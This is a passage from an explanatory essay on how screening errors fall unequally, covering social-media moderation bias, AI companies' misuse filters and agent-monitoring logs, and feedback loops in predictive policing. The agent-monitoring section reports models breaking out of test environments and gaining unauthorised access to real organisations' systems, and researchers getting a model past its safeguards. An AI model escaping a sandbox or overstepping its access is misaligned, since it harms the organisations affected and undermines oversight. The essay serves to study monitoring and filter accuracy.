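The TikTok paper also describes a 2021 survey by Oliver Haimson and colleagues. Black and trans users often said that platforms had removed rule-abiding posts about their experiences, whereas the posts conservative users lost had often broken the rules. The paper concludes that the moderation systems are biased against Black and trans creators. That may be right, but the survey relies on users' descriptions of their own removals. Even if moderators were no harsher towards these groups, hostile users could produce the same pattern by reporting them more often.

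### Filters and African American English

When a classifier scores every post once, everyone has the same exposure per post, so any inequality per post must come from the scores. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts two 2019 studies showing that scores could depend on dialect. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. Part of the problem came from how people labelled the training examples, since annotators called fewer tweets offensive when Sap's team told them the likely dialect.

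These results are old, but the problem persists. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model, and found that it scored text in African American English 1.8 times as toxic on average as text in standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate".

The number of posts a filter removes depends on its threshold as well as the average score. Suppose the scores of harmless posts follow exponential distributions, with averages of 0.05 in standard English and 0.09 in African American English. At a threshold of 0.2, the filter would wrongly flag 1.8% of the first group's posts and 10.8% of the second's, a ratio of six. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would reduce these rates to 0.005% and 0.39%, but the ratio would rise to about 85, so a larger share of the remaining errors would fall on posts in African American English.

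Toxic-bert is a small model of an older type, and platforms are moving to large language models. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company will switch to them over the next few years. Recent tests suggest that newer systems still handle African American English worse than standard English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, were 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences when the text was in African American Language. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open-weight language models tended to favour standard English even when continuing a passage in the dialect, especially after grammar such as "ain't nobody". Neither study asked a model to decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules. The results are a good reason to test language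 models before using them as moderators, but they don't show how many more posts the models would wrongly remove.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

Language can also determine whether a classifier scores a post at all. When violence broke out in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions independently, asked for an outside examination of possible bias. Meta hired BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on social responsibility, to conduct it, and BSR published its findings in September 2022.

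BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Software also flagged potentially rule-breaking Arabic posts at a much higher rate. More rule-breaking Hebrew posts seem to have stayed up, largely because Meta had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the preceding weeks. BSR found unintentional bias, but no sign that Meta or its staff intended to favour either side.

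Several factors contributed to the disparity between Palestinians and Israelis. Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, and the company may have sent posts to moderators who did not understand it. Its list of dangerous organisations drew on American terrorist designations, which focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim. The list included Hamas, which governed Gaza. Meta's rule against praising listed groups had no exception for what they did in government, so Palestinians could break it by praising their own authorities. Even correct enforcement therefore restricted Palestinians' political speech more than Israelis'.

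One bad entry on a list of blocked terms also hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results, when people were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites. A contractor had added the hashtag while copying names from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. Users reported the block on 11 May, four days after Israeli police entered the mosque during prayers.

BSR had no data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules. If more Arabic posts were violent or close to breaking the rules, moderators would have reviewed more of them and made more mistakes even with identical systems in both languages. The finding is good evidence of a heavier burden on Arabic speakers, but it doesn't show how much of that burden came from the classifiers, the lists or the posts themselves. The lack of a Hebrew classifier, however, was a choice about whom to scan, regardless of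 what people were posting.

In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. Since November 2024, it has sent Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the update gives no error rates from before or after the change. Meta dropped a proposal to track hate speech by the group it attacks, citing limited resources. BSR had also recommended a working Hebrew classifier. This would protect more of the people threatened by Hebrew posts, but it would narrow the gap in wrongful removals between Arabic and Hebrew partly by wrongly removing more Hebrew posts.

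### Extra review for selected accounts

Some of Meta's lists protect the people on them. Under its cross-check programme, posts by selected politicians, celebrities, news organisations and business partners received extra human review before Meta removed them. The Wall Street Journal exposed the programme's scale in 2021, and the Oversight Board examined it in a December 2022 opinion. The Board found that a decision took more than five days on average and that the posts generally stayed up in the meantime. It also found that the programme seemed to serve Meta's business interests more than its human rights commitments.

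Suppose Meta removes a selected account's post only if two of the moderators from the earlier example independently agree. The chance of removing a harmless post falls from 5% to 0.25%, while the chance of leaving up a rule-breaking one rises from 10% to 19%. In practice the protection would be weaker, because two people following the same rulebook tend to make the same mistakes.

Exempting some accounts doesn't increase anyone else's risk of a wrongful removal, but it spares the people best able to publicise mistakes, which may weaken the pressure to reduce errors. Extra review is easier to defend for a journalist in a war zone than for an advertiser, and the Board recommended that Meta prioritise speech that matters for human rights.

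### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official language. For the first half of 2025, Meta used the *overturn rate*, the share of automatic removals that it later reversed. The table compares Facebook's and Instagram's rates for seven of the 24 languages. The Instagram figures come from a separate report by Meta (2025). Moderators work across both platforms.

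| Language | Facebook | Instagram | Moderators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | 9.1% | 1 |
| Italian | 23.1% | 6.6% | 343 |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 6.1% | 3,045 |
| Danish | 16.2% | 22.1% | 23 |
| English | 10.7% | 6.7% | 310 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 16.8% | 3 |
| Slovenian | 5.9% | 12.2% | 13 |

Spanish has the lowest rate on Instagram and one of the highest on Facebook, so these rates don't simply measure how well Meta's systems understand each language. What people post on each platform and how readily they appeal probably matter at least as much. Meta's overall rate for the two platforms combined is 4.1%, lower than the rate for any language on either. The overall figure must therefore include many removals outside the language tables, perhaps of advertisements or accounts.

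The overturn rate, the share of removals reversed on appeal, counts only the mistakes that get corrected, so a low rate can mean that users have given up appealing. Suppose a fifth of removals are wrong in each of two languages, and every wronged user who appeals succeeds. If 10% of wronged users appeal in one language and 40% in the other, the overturn rates will be 2% and 8%.

A high reversal rate is more informative than a low one. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by Meta staff, show that successful appeals set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative. In their example, a platform aims for at most 3% of its removals to be wrong, and reverses 47,000 out of a million. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals were made for reasons other than correcting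 a mistake, such as goodwill. By the same reasoning, more than 10% of Facebook's automatic removals in Italian were wrong unless at least 57% of the reversals were not real corrections. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Act neither defines accuracy nor requires platforms to set a target in advance, so outsiders often have no standard for judging a published figure.

Standard templates for transparency reports took effect for the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first reports from eight platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

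Facebook reported 100% accuracy and 96% precision, but found only 52% of violations. These figures are compatible because accuracy counts every harmless post the software leaves up as a correct decision. If 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, software with that precision and detection rate removes 520 of them, misses 480, and removes about 22 harmless posts. It makes about 500 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.95%. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for users' posts while finding 0.15% of violations.

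Other official figures use different denominators. The European Commission says platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, a figure that excludes users who didn't appeal. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content worldwide and that about one removal in ten was wrong. The first figure's denominator includes hundreds of billions of posts on which Meta took no action. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These global averages could hide an uneven distribution of errors among users.

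Meta already has most of what it would need to compare wrongful removals across languages. Its *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company estimates wrongful removals in each policy area by multiplying the number of removals by the share found to be wrong in a sample, then adds up the results. If Meta did the same for each language and divided by the number of people who post in it, it would have the rate of wrongful removals per user. Finding the rate for speakers of Palestinian Arabic or African American English would be harder, because Meta would first have to estimate which users speak them.

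## Misuse filters and agent-monitoring logs at AI companies

Hardly anyone except the user sees a chatbot conversation, so AI companies can't rely on other people to report dangerous ones the way social media platforms can. Instead, they use software to scan conversations for requests such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Companies also scan the logs of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as running commands and editing files, for misbehaviour by the model itself. Screening errors in these two pools may fall unequally across professions, languages, teams, types of task and models.

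### One per cent of conversations, two thirds of the false flags

Suppose a filter scans 10 million harmless conversations, 1% of them from biologists and security specialists. It wrongly flags 2% of those and 0.01% of the rest.

| | Biologists and security specialists | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.01% |
| False flags | 2,000 | 990 |
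| Share of all false flags | 67% | 33% |

The specialists' false positive rate is 200 times as high because their ordinary work resembles the misuse the filter is meant to detect. Someone developing a vaccine may ask the same question about a virus as someone developing a weapon. More frequent scanning does not explain the difference, because the filter scans each conversation once.

The filter's overall false positive rate is 0.03%, which would look excellent in a company's report. If the company eliminated every false flag outside the two professions, the overall rate would fall by a third, but specialists in those professions would be wrongly flagged as often as before. The overall rate also depends on who the customers are. If specialists accounted for 10% of the conversations, the same filter would have an overall rate of 0.21%, seven times as high.

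### Filters tuned on everyday conversations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures for several generations of its filters. Its researchers write a list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution, and use it to produce training examples for a separate AI model that acts as the filter. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 44% of traffic on the company's chat site, and an improved version refused about 1.74%. A filter for chemical weapons alone added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to compare professions or languages.

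The next generation works in two stages. A probe that uses little compute checks the model's internal activity as the model writes, and passes anything suspicious to a classifier that uses more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025, in which the probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of what the probe passed on. The 0.05% includes correct flags, so the false positive rate was lower.

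The same paper also compares several filters, each with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Although the filters refused the same share of these conversations, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A company that tunes a filter on everyday conversations controls how often it interrupts the typical user, but the rate for scientists can be much higher.

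### Claude Fable 5 and the switch to a weaker model

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the public. When its filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers), a weaker model, at launch Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that they would catch most requests related to biology and chemistry.

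A session can include many requests, so this 5% is not comparable with the earlier 0.05% of queries. If each session had 20 requests and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The Fable filters also cover far more subjects.

Independent tests of the model suggest how much the rate can vary with the pool. The Batch's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56%. If the testers counted every blocked question as a wrong answer, the filters blocked about 40% of the questions. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the system passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled itself, 17.6% of those diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may also have been harder,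 so the difference in pass rates doesn't reliably show how much a flag worsens the user's results.

Anthropic has since changed the filters several times.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect the company reported |
|---|---|---|
| July | New cybersecurity filter | More false flags in routine coding and debugging |
| August | New biology filter | About 85% fewer switches on biology requests |
| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session |
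| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The July change followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the new filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also interrupts programmers' harmless work more often than before.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, splits the 55% fall in blocks for the November release into a fall of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If all the blocks were in these two subjects, cybersecurity accounted for about three quarters of them before the change. Biology's share would then have risen from a quarter to a third, even though biologists also had fewer blocks.

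None of these announcements gives a false positive rate for any profession or language. An outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, groups harmless exam questions by academic subject, but the rate for a subject can't be used as the rate for a profession, because students and hobbyists ask about biology too.

### When a flag on harmless work counts as correct

The 85% fall in biology switches mostly helped people asking everyday questions, such as those about symptoms or laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the model still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and so "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Suppose 900 of every 1,000 switches had concerned everyday questions and 100 had concerned research. Removing 850 of the everyday ones would leave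 150 switches, 100 of them for research, so researchers' share would rise from 10% to two thirds.

By the company's definition, most of those 100 are not errors, because the filter is supposed to catch dual-use requests, which could serve a beneficial or a harmful purpose. A scientist making a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against, so flagging a request for help with that work counts as correct even if the scientist is innocent. A false positive rate that counts only requests outside the filter's scope therefore leaves out much of the burden on biologists.

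Anthropic also blocks requests in what it calls a "safety margin" around the dual-use requests. It considers these very likely harmless but blocks them in case a few are not. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Flags in the margin are false positives in the ordinary sense, but the company chose to accept them.

Changing the rules can also reduce false positives. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the September improvement to a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. The filter still redirects penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability).

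The consequences of a flag depend on its subject. Users can turn off the automatic switch to a weaker model. A flag then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to the weaker model themselves. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-model-development filters block before any output. It doesn't charge for requests that other filters block at that point. Anthropic says the charged categories had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Charging only in those categories is a sensible way to limit wrongful charges, but a biologist still pays when the filter blocks a legitimate dual-use question.

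### Specialists' complaints and the company's reply

Complaints began before Fable 5. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (April 2026), Helton described asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, about new settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. The filter refused the request as a possible violation of Anthropic's usage policy.

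After the launch of Fable 5, security researchers complained that even simple code analysis set off the filters, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, was among those who reported unwanted switches, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. The security firm CovertSwarm writes in its post *Claude Fable 5* that a general office worker would barely notice flags in 5% of sessions, but that for anyone in security "that 5% is the job".

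These accounts show that the filters stop some ordinary professional work. They can't show how often, because people whose requests go through have no reason to write about it. Complaints can also undercount mistaken flags, since users can't complain about a flag they never see, and some of Fable 5's safeguards were invisible at first. Anthropic made them visible after a backlash and apologised for "not getting the balance right". In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, it warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the filters improved. It asked users to report mistaken flags and said these reports help it tune the filters.

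Anthropic defends the broad biology filter by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic, which justifies acting on a flag even when it is very likely to be wrong. It adds that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while researchers refined the filter.

The second argument is good. If Anthropic had delayed the release, biologists would have kept using Opus 4.8, which already answered their blocked requests. Releasing the model with the filter gave other people a better model and took nothing from biologists. Withholding it from everyone would have made access more equal only by leaving others worse off. But the argument covers only the time needed to build a better filter, and it is weaker for people who compete with those who have full access. A security consultant, for example, may lose work to a rival whose model doesn't stop halfway through a test.

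### Vetted access

Anthropic mainly helps specialists by checking who they are and then relaxing the filters. Claude Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, but with looser restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two ways to get access, one for security teams and one for life scientists. OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that such schemes give AI companies a say in which defenders can use the most advanced tools.

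The security programme has three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. Organisations can apply for all three, and the US government helps review every applicant for the highest. Anthropic may reject an organisation because it cannot confirm what the organisation does, because of the laws where the organisation operates, or because the organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

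Vetting reduces the total number of false flags, but only the specialists who are admitted benefit. In the example above, suppose half of the specialists' conversations move to a programme with a false positive rate of 0.2%. The specialists' false flags fall from 2,000 to 1,100, of which 1,000 belong to those outside the programme. That group now accounts for 0.5% of all conversations but 48% of all false flags. The average rate for specialists falls from 2% to 1.1%, but it is 0.2% inside the programme and still 2% outside it. Those outside are likely to include students, freelancers and researchers in countries the programme has not reached. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic offered it only to a set of American organisations.

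Vetted users also accept closer scrutiny. By default, the security programme requires Anthropic to keep their data to monitor for misuse, and to have humans review automated flags. A penetration tester who joins may therefore have fewer requests blocked but more of them read by people at the company. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had already introduced a rule that it would keep all traffic to this class of model for 30 days, although some business customers are exempt.

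Some specialists may get an exemption through other routes. Anthropic told applicants for its rare disease research grants that projects likely to trigger the biology filters might be eligible for one.

### Longer runs, more false flags

Automated checks run on every request to Fable 5, and an agent can send hundreds of requests during one job. If each request has a 0.05% chance of being flagged, a person who asks a chatbot three questions has a 0.15% chance of being interrupted, while a programmer whose agent sends 200 requests has a chance of about 10%.

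The same thing happens when a monitor checks an agent's actions for misbehaviour. As in a search of a watchlist, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − (1 − f)^n, where f is now the false flag rate per action and n is the number of actions in the run. If the actions are independent and f is 0.1%, this gives:

| Actions in the run | Chance of at least one false flag |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 50 | 5% |
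| 200 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Suppose one team gives its agents 1,000 short jobs of 50 actions each, and another gives them 50 long jobs of 1,000 actions each. Each team's agents take 50,000 actions, and each team can expect 50 false flags. But the flags interrupt about 49 of the first team's 1,000 jobs and about 32 of the second team's 50.

The burden depends on what a flag triggers. If it only adds a line to a reviewer's queue, the two teams create the same amount of work for the reviewer. If it stops the run and the agent has to start again, a 50-action job takes about 51 actions on average, and a 1,000-action job takes about 1,720.

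The length of runs can also distort comparisons between models. Companies tend to give their newest model the longest tasks, so it will have more flagged runs than an older model even if both behave equally well. Comparing flags per action would be fairer, provided the tasks are similar. An agent testing a company's defences does things that look like an attack, so its team will have more false flags than a team whose agents format spreadsheets.

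In practice false flags cluster, as false face matches do, because an agent may run the same harmless command hundreds of times, and a monitor that wrongly flags it once will probably do so again. If the average is one false flag per 1,000-action run, 5% of runs could have 20 each and the rest none. The 63% figure, which assumes independent errors, is therefore too high for such a monitor, but the few affected teams would get the same false flags every day.

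An operator would need a false-flag rate of about 0.005% per action, a twentieth of the original, to bring the risk for a 1,000-action run down to 5%. Raising the threshold enough to reach that rate would make the monitor miss more real misbehaviour. Adding a second check on flagged actions, like the one in Anthropic's two-stage filter, may miss less. If it cleared 99% of the false flags, only about 1% of 1,000-action runs would still have a false flag.

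### Which agent logs companies examine

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that in three cases a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

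The search was worthwhile and found serious incidents. But the company searched only security tests, so the three cases cannot show that agents misbehave more in security work than in other work. Random checks of unflagged logs from other kinds of task would help make that comparison.

Coverage also varies with where an agent runs and who owns it. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, does not yet support human review of automated flags, so the security programme is open there only to certain customers. Under a new arrangement for businesses, customers keep the data in their own cloud storage and by default do any human review themselves. Two companies could then judge the same flag differently, and an employee's chance of having a mistaken flag cleared would depend on the employer.

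Anthropic says its automated pre-release audit of a model's behaviour has less visibility into very long tasks and settings where several agents work together. A per-action monitor would also raise the most false flags per run in those tasks, so few flags from long runs suggest good behaviour only if the monitor covered those runs.

Anthropic's announcements give the percentage by which interventions in coding sessions fell, but not the number of interventions, how many a person reviewed or how many proved correct. They also don't break the figures down by team, length of run or type of task. Outsiders therefore cannot work out the precision of the flags or how much the errors affect any team.

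## Feedback from past checks and the use of random samples

Anthropic's search of its cybersecurity test logs could not reveal what happened in the logs it left out, and most operators of screeners have the same problem. They learn the truth about a case only by checking it, and they mostly check what the screener flagged. If they then use the results to train the next screener or compile the next watchlist, past checks influence who is checked in the future.

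### Answers only for the cases somebody checked

A model learns from *labels*, the true answers for past cases, such as "fraud" or "no fraud". The problem of *selective labels* arises when earlier decisions determine which cases get a label. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart attacks, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem in 2017. Medical researchers have long known of a similar problem, verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, a new screening method will seem to miss fewer patients than it does, because nobody counts the sick people who looked well.

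*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain the problem. Courts use risk tools to predict whether defendants would miss their trial or commit another crime if released. When a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including child welfare, hiring, lending, financial auditing and content moderation.

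Statisticians can sometimes correct for the gap by giving more weight to kinds of case that investigators rarely checked. If they checked one in ten claims from pensioners and one in two from students, each checked pensioner counts five times as much as each checked student. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced which cases were checked and every kind of case had some chance of a check. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs assumptions of this sort to get exact answers. If a judge also reacted to something unrecorded, the paper can give only a range.

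*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that the correction often fails even when the records are complete. If officials never check pensioners, for example, the records contain no checked pensioners to count more heavily. The paper suggests filling such gaps with the experts' decisions where they consistently agree. That is sensible if they agree for good reasons, but it would also copy any prejudice they share.

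Feedback can occur through a reference list as well as a model. Suppose 2% of the people in each of two communities are offenders, and police check 2,000 people in one and 500 in the other. They will add about 40 people to the custody database from the first community and 10 from the second. Innocent people from the first community will then have more potential lookalikes in the database, so later searches will be more likely to match them falsely.

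### An urn with two districts

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn model to show how patrol records can mislead the people who plan patrols. One officer covers two districts. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, marked with the district where the crime happened. Each morning the planner draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the district marked on it, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the planner adds another ball for that district. Any crime in the other district that day goes unrecorded.

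In the invented run below, crime is equally common in both districts, and an officer finds one on half of all visits.

| Day | Balls for A and B | Chance of a visit to A | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 50% | Officer visits A and finds a crime |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 67% | Officer visits A and finds nothing |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 67% | Officer visits A and finds a crime |
| 4 | 3 and 1 | 75% | Officer visits B and finds nothing |
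| 5 | 3 and 1 | 75% | Officer visits A and finds a crime |
| 6 | 4 and 1 | 80% | |

By the sixth day, going by the records, four fifths of crime appears to happen in A. Each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before, so the split eventually settles, but early luck largely determines its final value. If each district starts with one ball, every final split is equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that one of the two identical districts will end up with at least 80% of the visits. Starting from the sixth day, A has a 94% chance of getting more than half of the visits in the long run.

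Most police forces start with a long history, so their urn holds many balls instead of two. If it begins with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, A's share will usually settle between 50% and 69%. If the 60 to 40 split arose only because police used to patrol A more, the urn will tend to preserve that imbalance forever. The imbalance won't grow on average, though, so "runaway" is the wrong word for districts with equal crime.

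If visits uncover a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B, Ensign and colleagues prove that B will eventually get all the visits, when it should get 52%. In the simplest urn model, this takes a very long time. Starting from one ball each and ignoring chance, B would need about 31 billion recorded crimes to reach 90% of the visits. Real systems discard old data, which speeds up the shift. In a simulation of two Oakland districts where each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, the planner was sending every patrol to the busier district within 1,000 days, although the estimated crime rates justified only 57%.

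Crimes that residents report can limit the feedback loop, because people can report a burglary whether or not an officer is nearby. If district A has twice as much crime as district B, it should get 67% of the visits. It gets 100% if the allocation uses only crimes that officers discover, and 73% if it gives equal weight to discovered crimes and accurate reports. If the two districts have equal crime, giving accurate reports any weight will eventually restore an even split. But residents report some kinds of crime more readily than others, and some neighbourhoods trust the police less than others do.

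### Discounting crimes found where police look most

Ensign and colleagues' correction discards some of the records. When an officer finds a crime in one district, the planner draws a second ball and adds a new ball for that district only if the second ball is for the other district. The more often police visit a district, the larger the share of its discovered crimes the planner ignores.

Suppose officers spend 900 days in district A and 100 in district B, and find a crime on 20% of days in each. They record 180 crimes in A and 20 in B. The planner keeps 10% of A's records and 90% of B's, which leaves 18 records for each district.

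Another method, *inverse-probability weighting*, keeps every record and divides each district's count by its chance of a visit, which gives 180 ÷ 0.9 = 200 for A and 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200 for B. Survey statisticians have used it since the 1950s. It makes better use of the data, but a single recorded crime in a rarely visited district has a very large effect on the estimate. If police never visit a district, neither method can estimate how much crime it has.

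The correction also assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search more people per visit in A, they will find more crime there even when offending is equal, and correcting for the number of visits won't remove the difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might stop working if discovered or reported crimes do not match true crime rates.

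### The Oakland simulation

Their work built on a simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, whose *To predict and serve?* (2016) examined PredPol, a program that forecast where crime would happen by assuming that each crime, like an earthquake, raised the risk of others nearby. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, they ran it on 2010 reports of drug crime in Oakland, California. They used public health surveys to estimate where people who used drugs lived. When the simulated patrols' discoveries went back into the program, its forecasts drifted away from the estimated pattern of drug use, and it repeatedly sent officers to the same neighbourhoods.

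Ensign and colleagues use this data to show how misleading the records were. Police had recorded 609 incidents in the busiest district and 7 in another that the researchers picked at random, a ratio of 87 to 1. The estimated rates of drug use were 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. When the researchers filtered PredPol's input with their correction, its patrol shares were still noisy but varied around the right level instead of swinging widely from one run to the next.

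Some readers objected that PredPol used crime reports, not arrests. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that the simulation had also used a version of the Oakland police's crime reports. That answers the objection as stated, but drug use is unusual in that it seldom has a victim who calls the police, so the feedback loop should be weaker for burglary.

A field trial gives some support to PredPol's defenders. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed an experiment in Los Angeles and found that the racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between patrols that followed the algorithm and patrols that followed a human analyst's forecasts. Mohler had helped to create PredPol. The result is evidence that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts, but the analysts also worked from police records,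 and the trial can't show whether both repeated a bias in those records.

### Harcourt's ratchet and the case for targeting

Bernard Harcourt, a law professor, had described a similar loop in his book *Against Prediction* (2007), which is about profiling people instead of places. In a hypothetical city of a million people, a minority makes up 20% of the population. Offenders make up 6% of the minority and 4% of everybody else, so the minority accounts for 27% of offenders. Police can check 100,000 people a year.

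If they check people at random, they will find 4,400 offenders, 27% of them from the minority. If they devote half of their checks to the minority, they will find 5,000, 60% of them from the minority. If they then divide each year's checks in proportion to each group's share of the offenders found the year before, the minority's share of offenders found will rise to 69% and then 77%, while its share of all offenders stays at 27%. The people in prison or on probation will resemble the offending population less and less. Harcourt calls this the *ratchet effect*, a "disproportionality that grows over time" (quoted in Diggit Magazine).

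*Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018), a reply to the book, argues that profiling is always efficient if police do it properly, and that the ratchet argument rests on questionable assumptions. The example supports part of this, because targeting finds more offenders with the same number of checks when base rates really differ. In the example, it finds 600 more.

But finding more offenders does not necessarily reduce crime. In *Harcourt contra divinationem*, Shalizi sets out the model behind Harcourt's argument, in which the effect on crime depends on how people respond to being watched. Suppose extra checks lower the minority's offending rate from 6% to 5.8%, while fewer checks raise the majority's from 4% to 4.1%. The city then has 400 fewer offenders in the minority and 800 more in the majority. Targeting the group with the higher offending rate is therefore not always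 efficient. Police may still be right to target a group if its members respond to policing at least as much as other people do, but they would need evidence of that.

Targeting also requires the police to know that the rates are 6% and 4%. They can't work out those rates from their arrest totals, because the totals depend on whom they checked.

### A random sample of unflagged cases

An operator can find out what its screener misses by checking some unflagged cases at random. Suppose a screener flags 1,000 of one million cases, and investigators confirm 400 of them. Its precision is 40%, but nobody knows how many real cases are among the other 999,000. Investigators choose 2,000 of these at random, check them as thoroughly as the flagged ones, and find 2 real cases. That rate, one in 1,000, implies that the screener missed about 1,000 real cases.

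Two finds are too few for a precise estimate. A sample of 2,000 could produce two finds by chance if the long-run average were as low as 0.24 or as high as 7.2. Each find represents about 500 missed cases, so the 95% range for missed cases is roughly 120 to 3,600, and the screener may have found between 10% and 77% of the real cases. Even this wide range is useful, because without the sample an operator might assume that the 400 confirmed cases were nearly all there were.

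The range narrows slowly as the sample grows. If investigators checked 20,000 unflagged cases and found 20 real cases, the estimate would still be about 1,000, with a range of roughly 610 to 1,540. If they checked 2,000 and found none, the screener could still plausibly have missed up to about 1,500 real cases.

The sample can also improve the next version of the screener. Investigators checked every flagged case, so each counts once in the training data. Each sampled unflagged case had a 1 in 499.5 chance of a check, so it counts 499.5 times. With those weights, the training data represent the whole pool, not just the cases the old screener flagged. Two missed cases are too few to improve a model's detection much, so an operator would need to collect samples over several years.

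### Oversampling small groups

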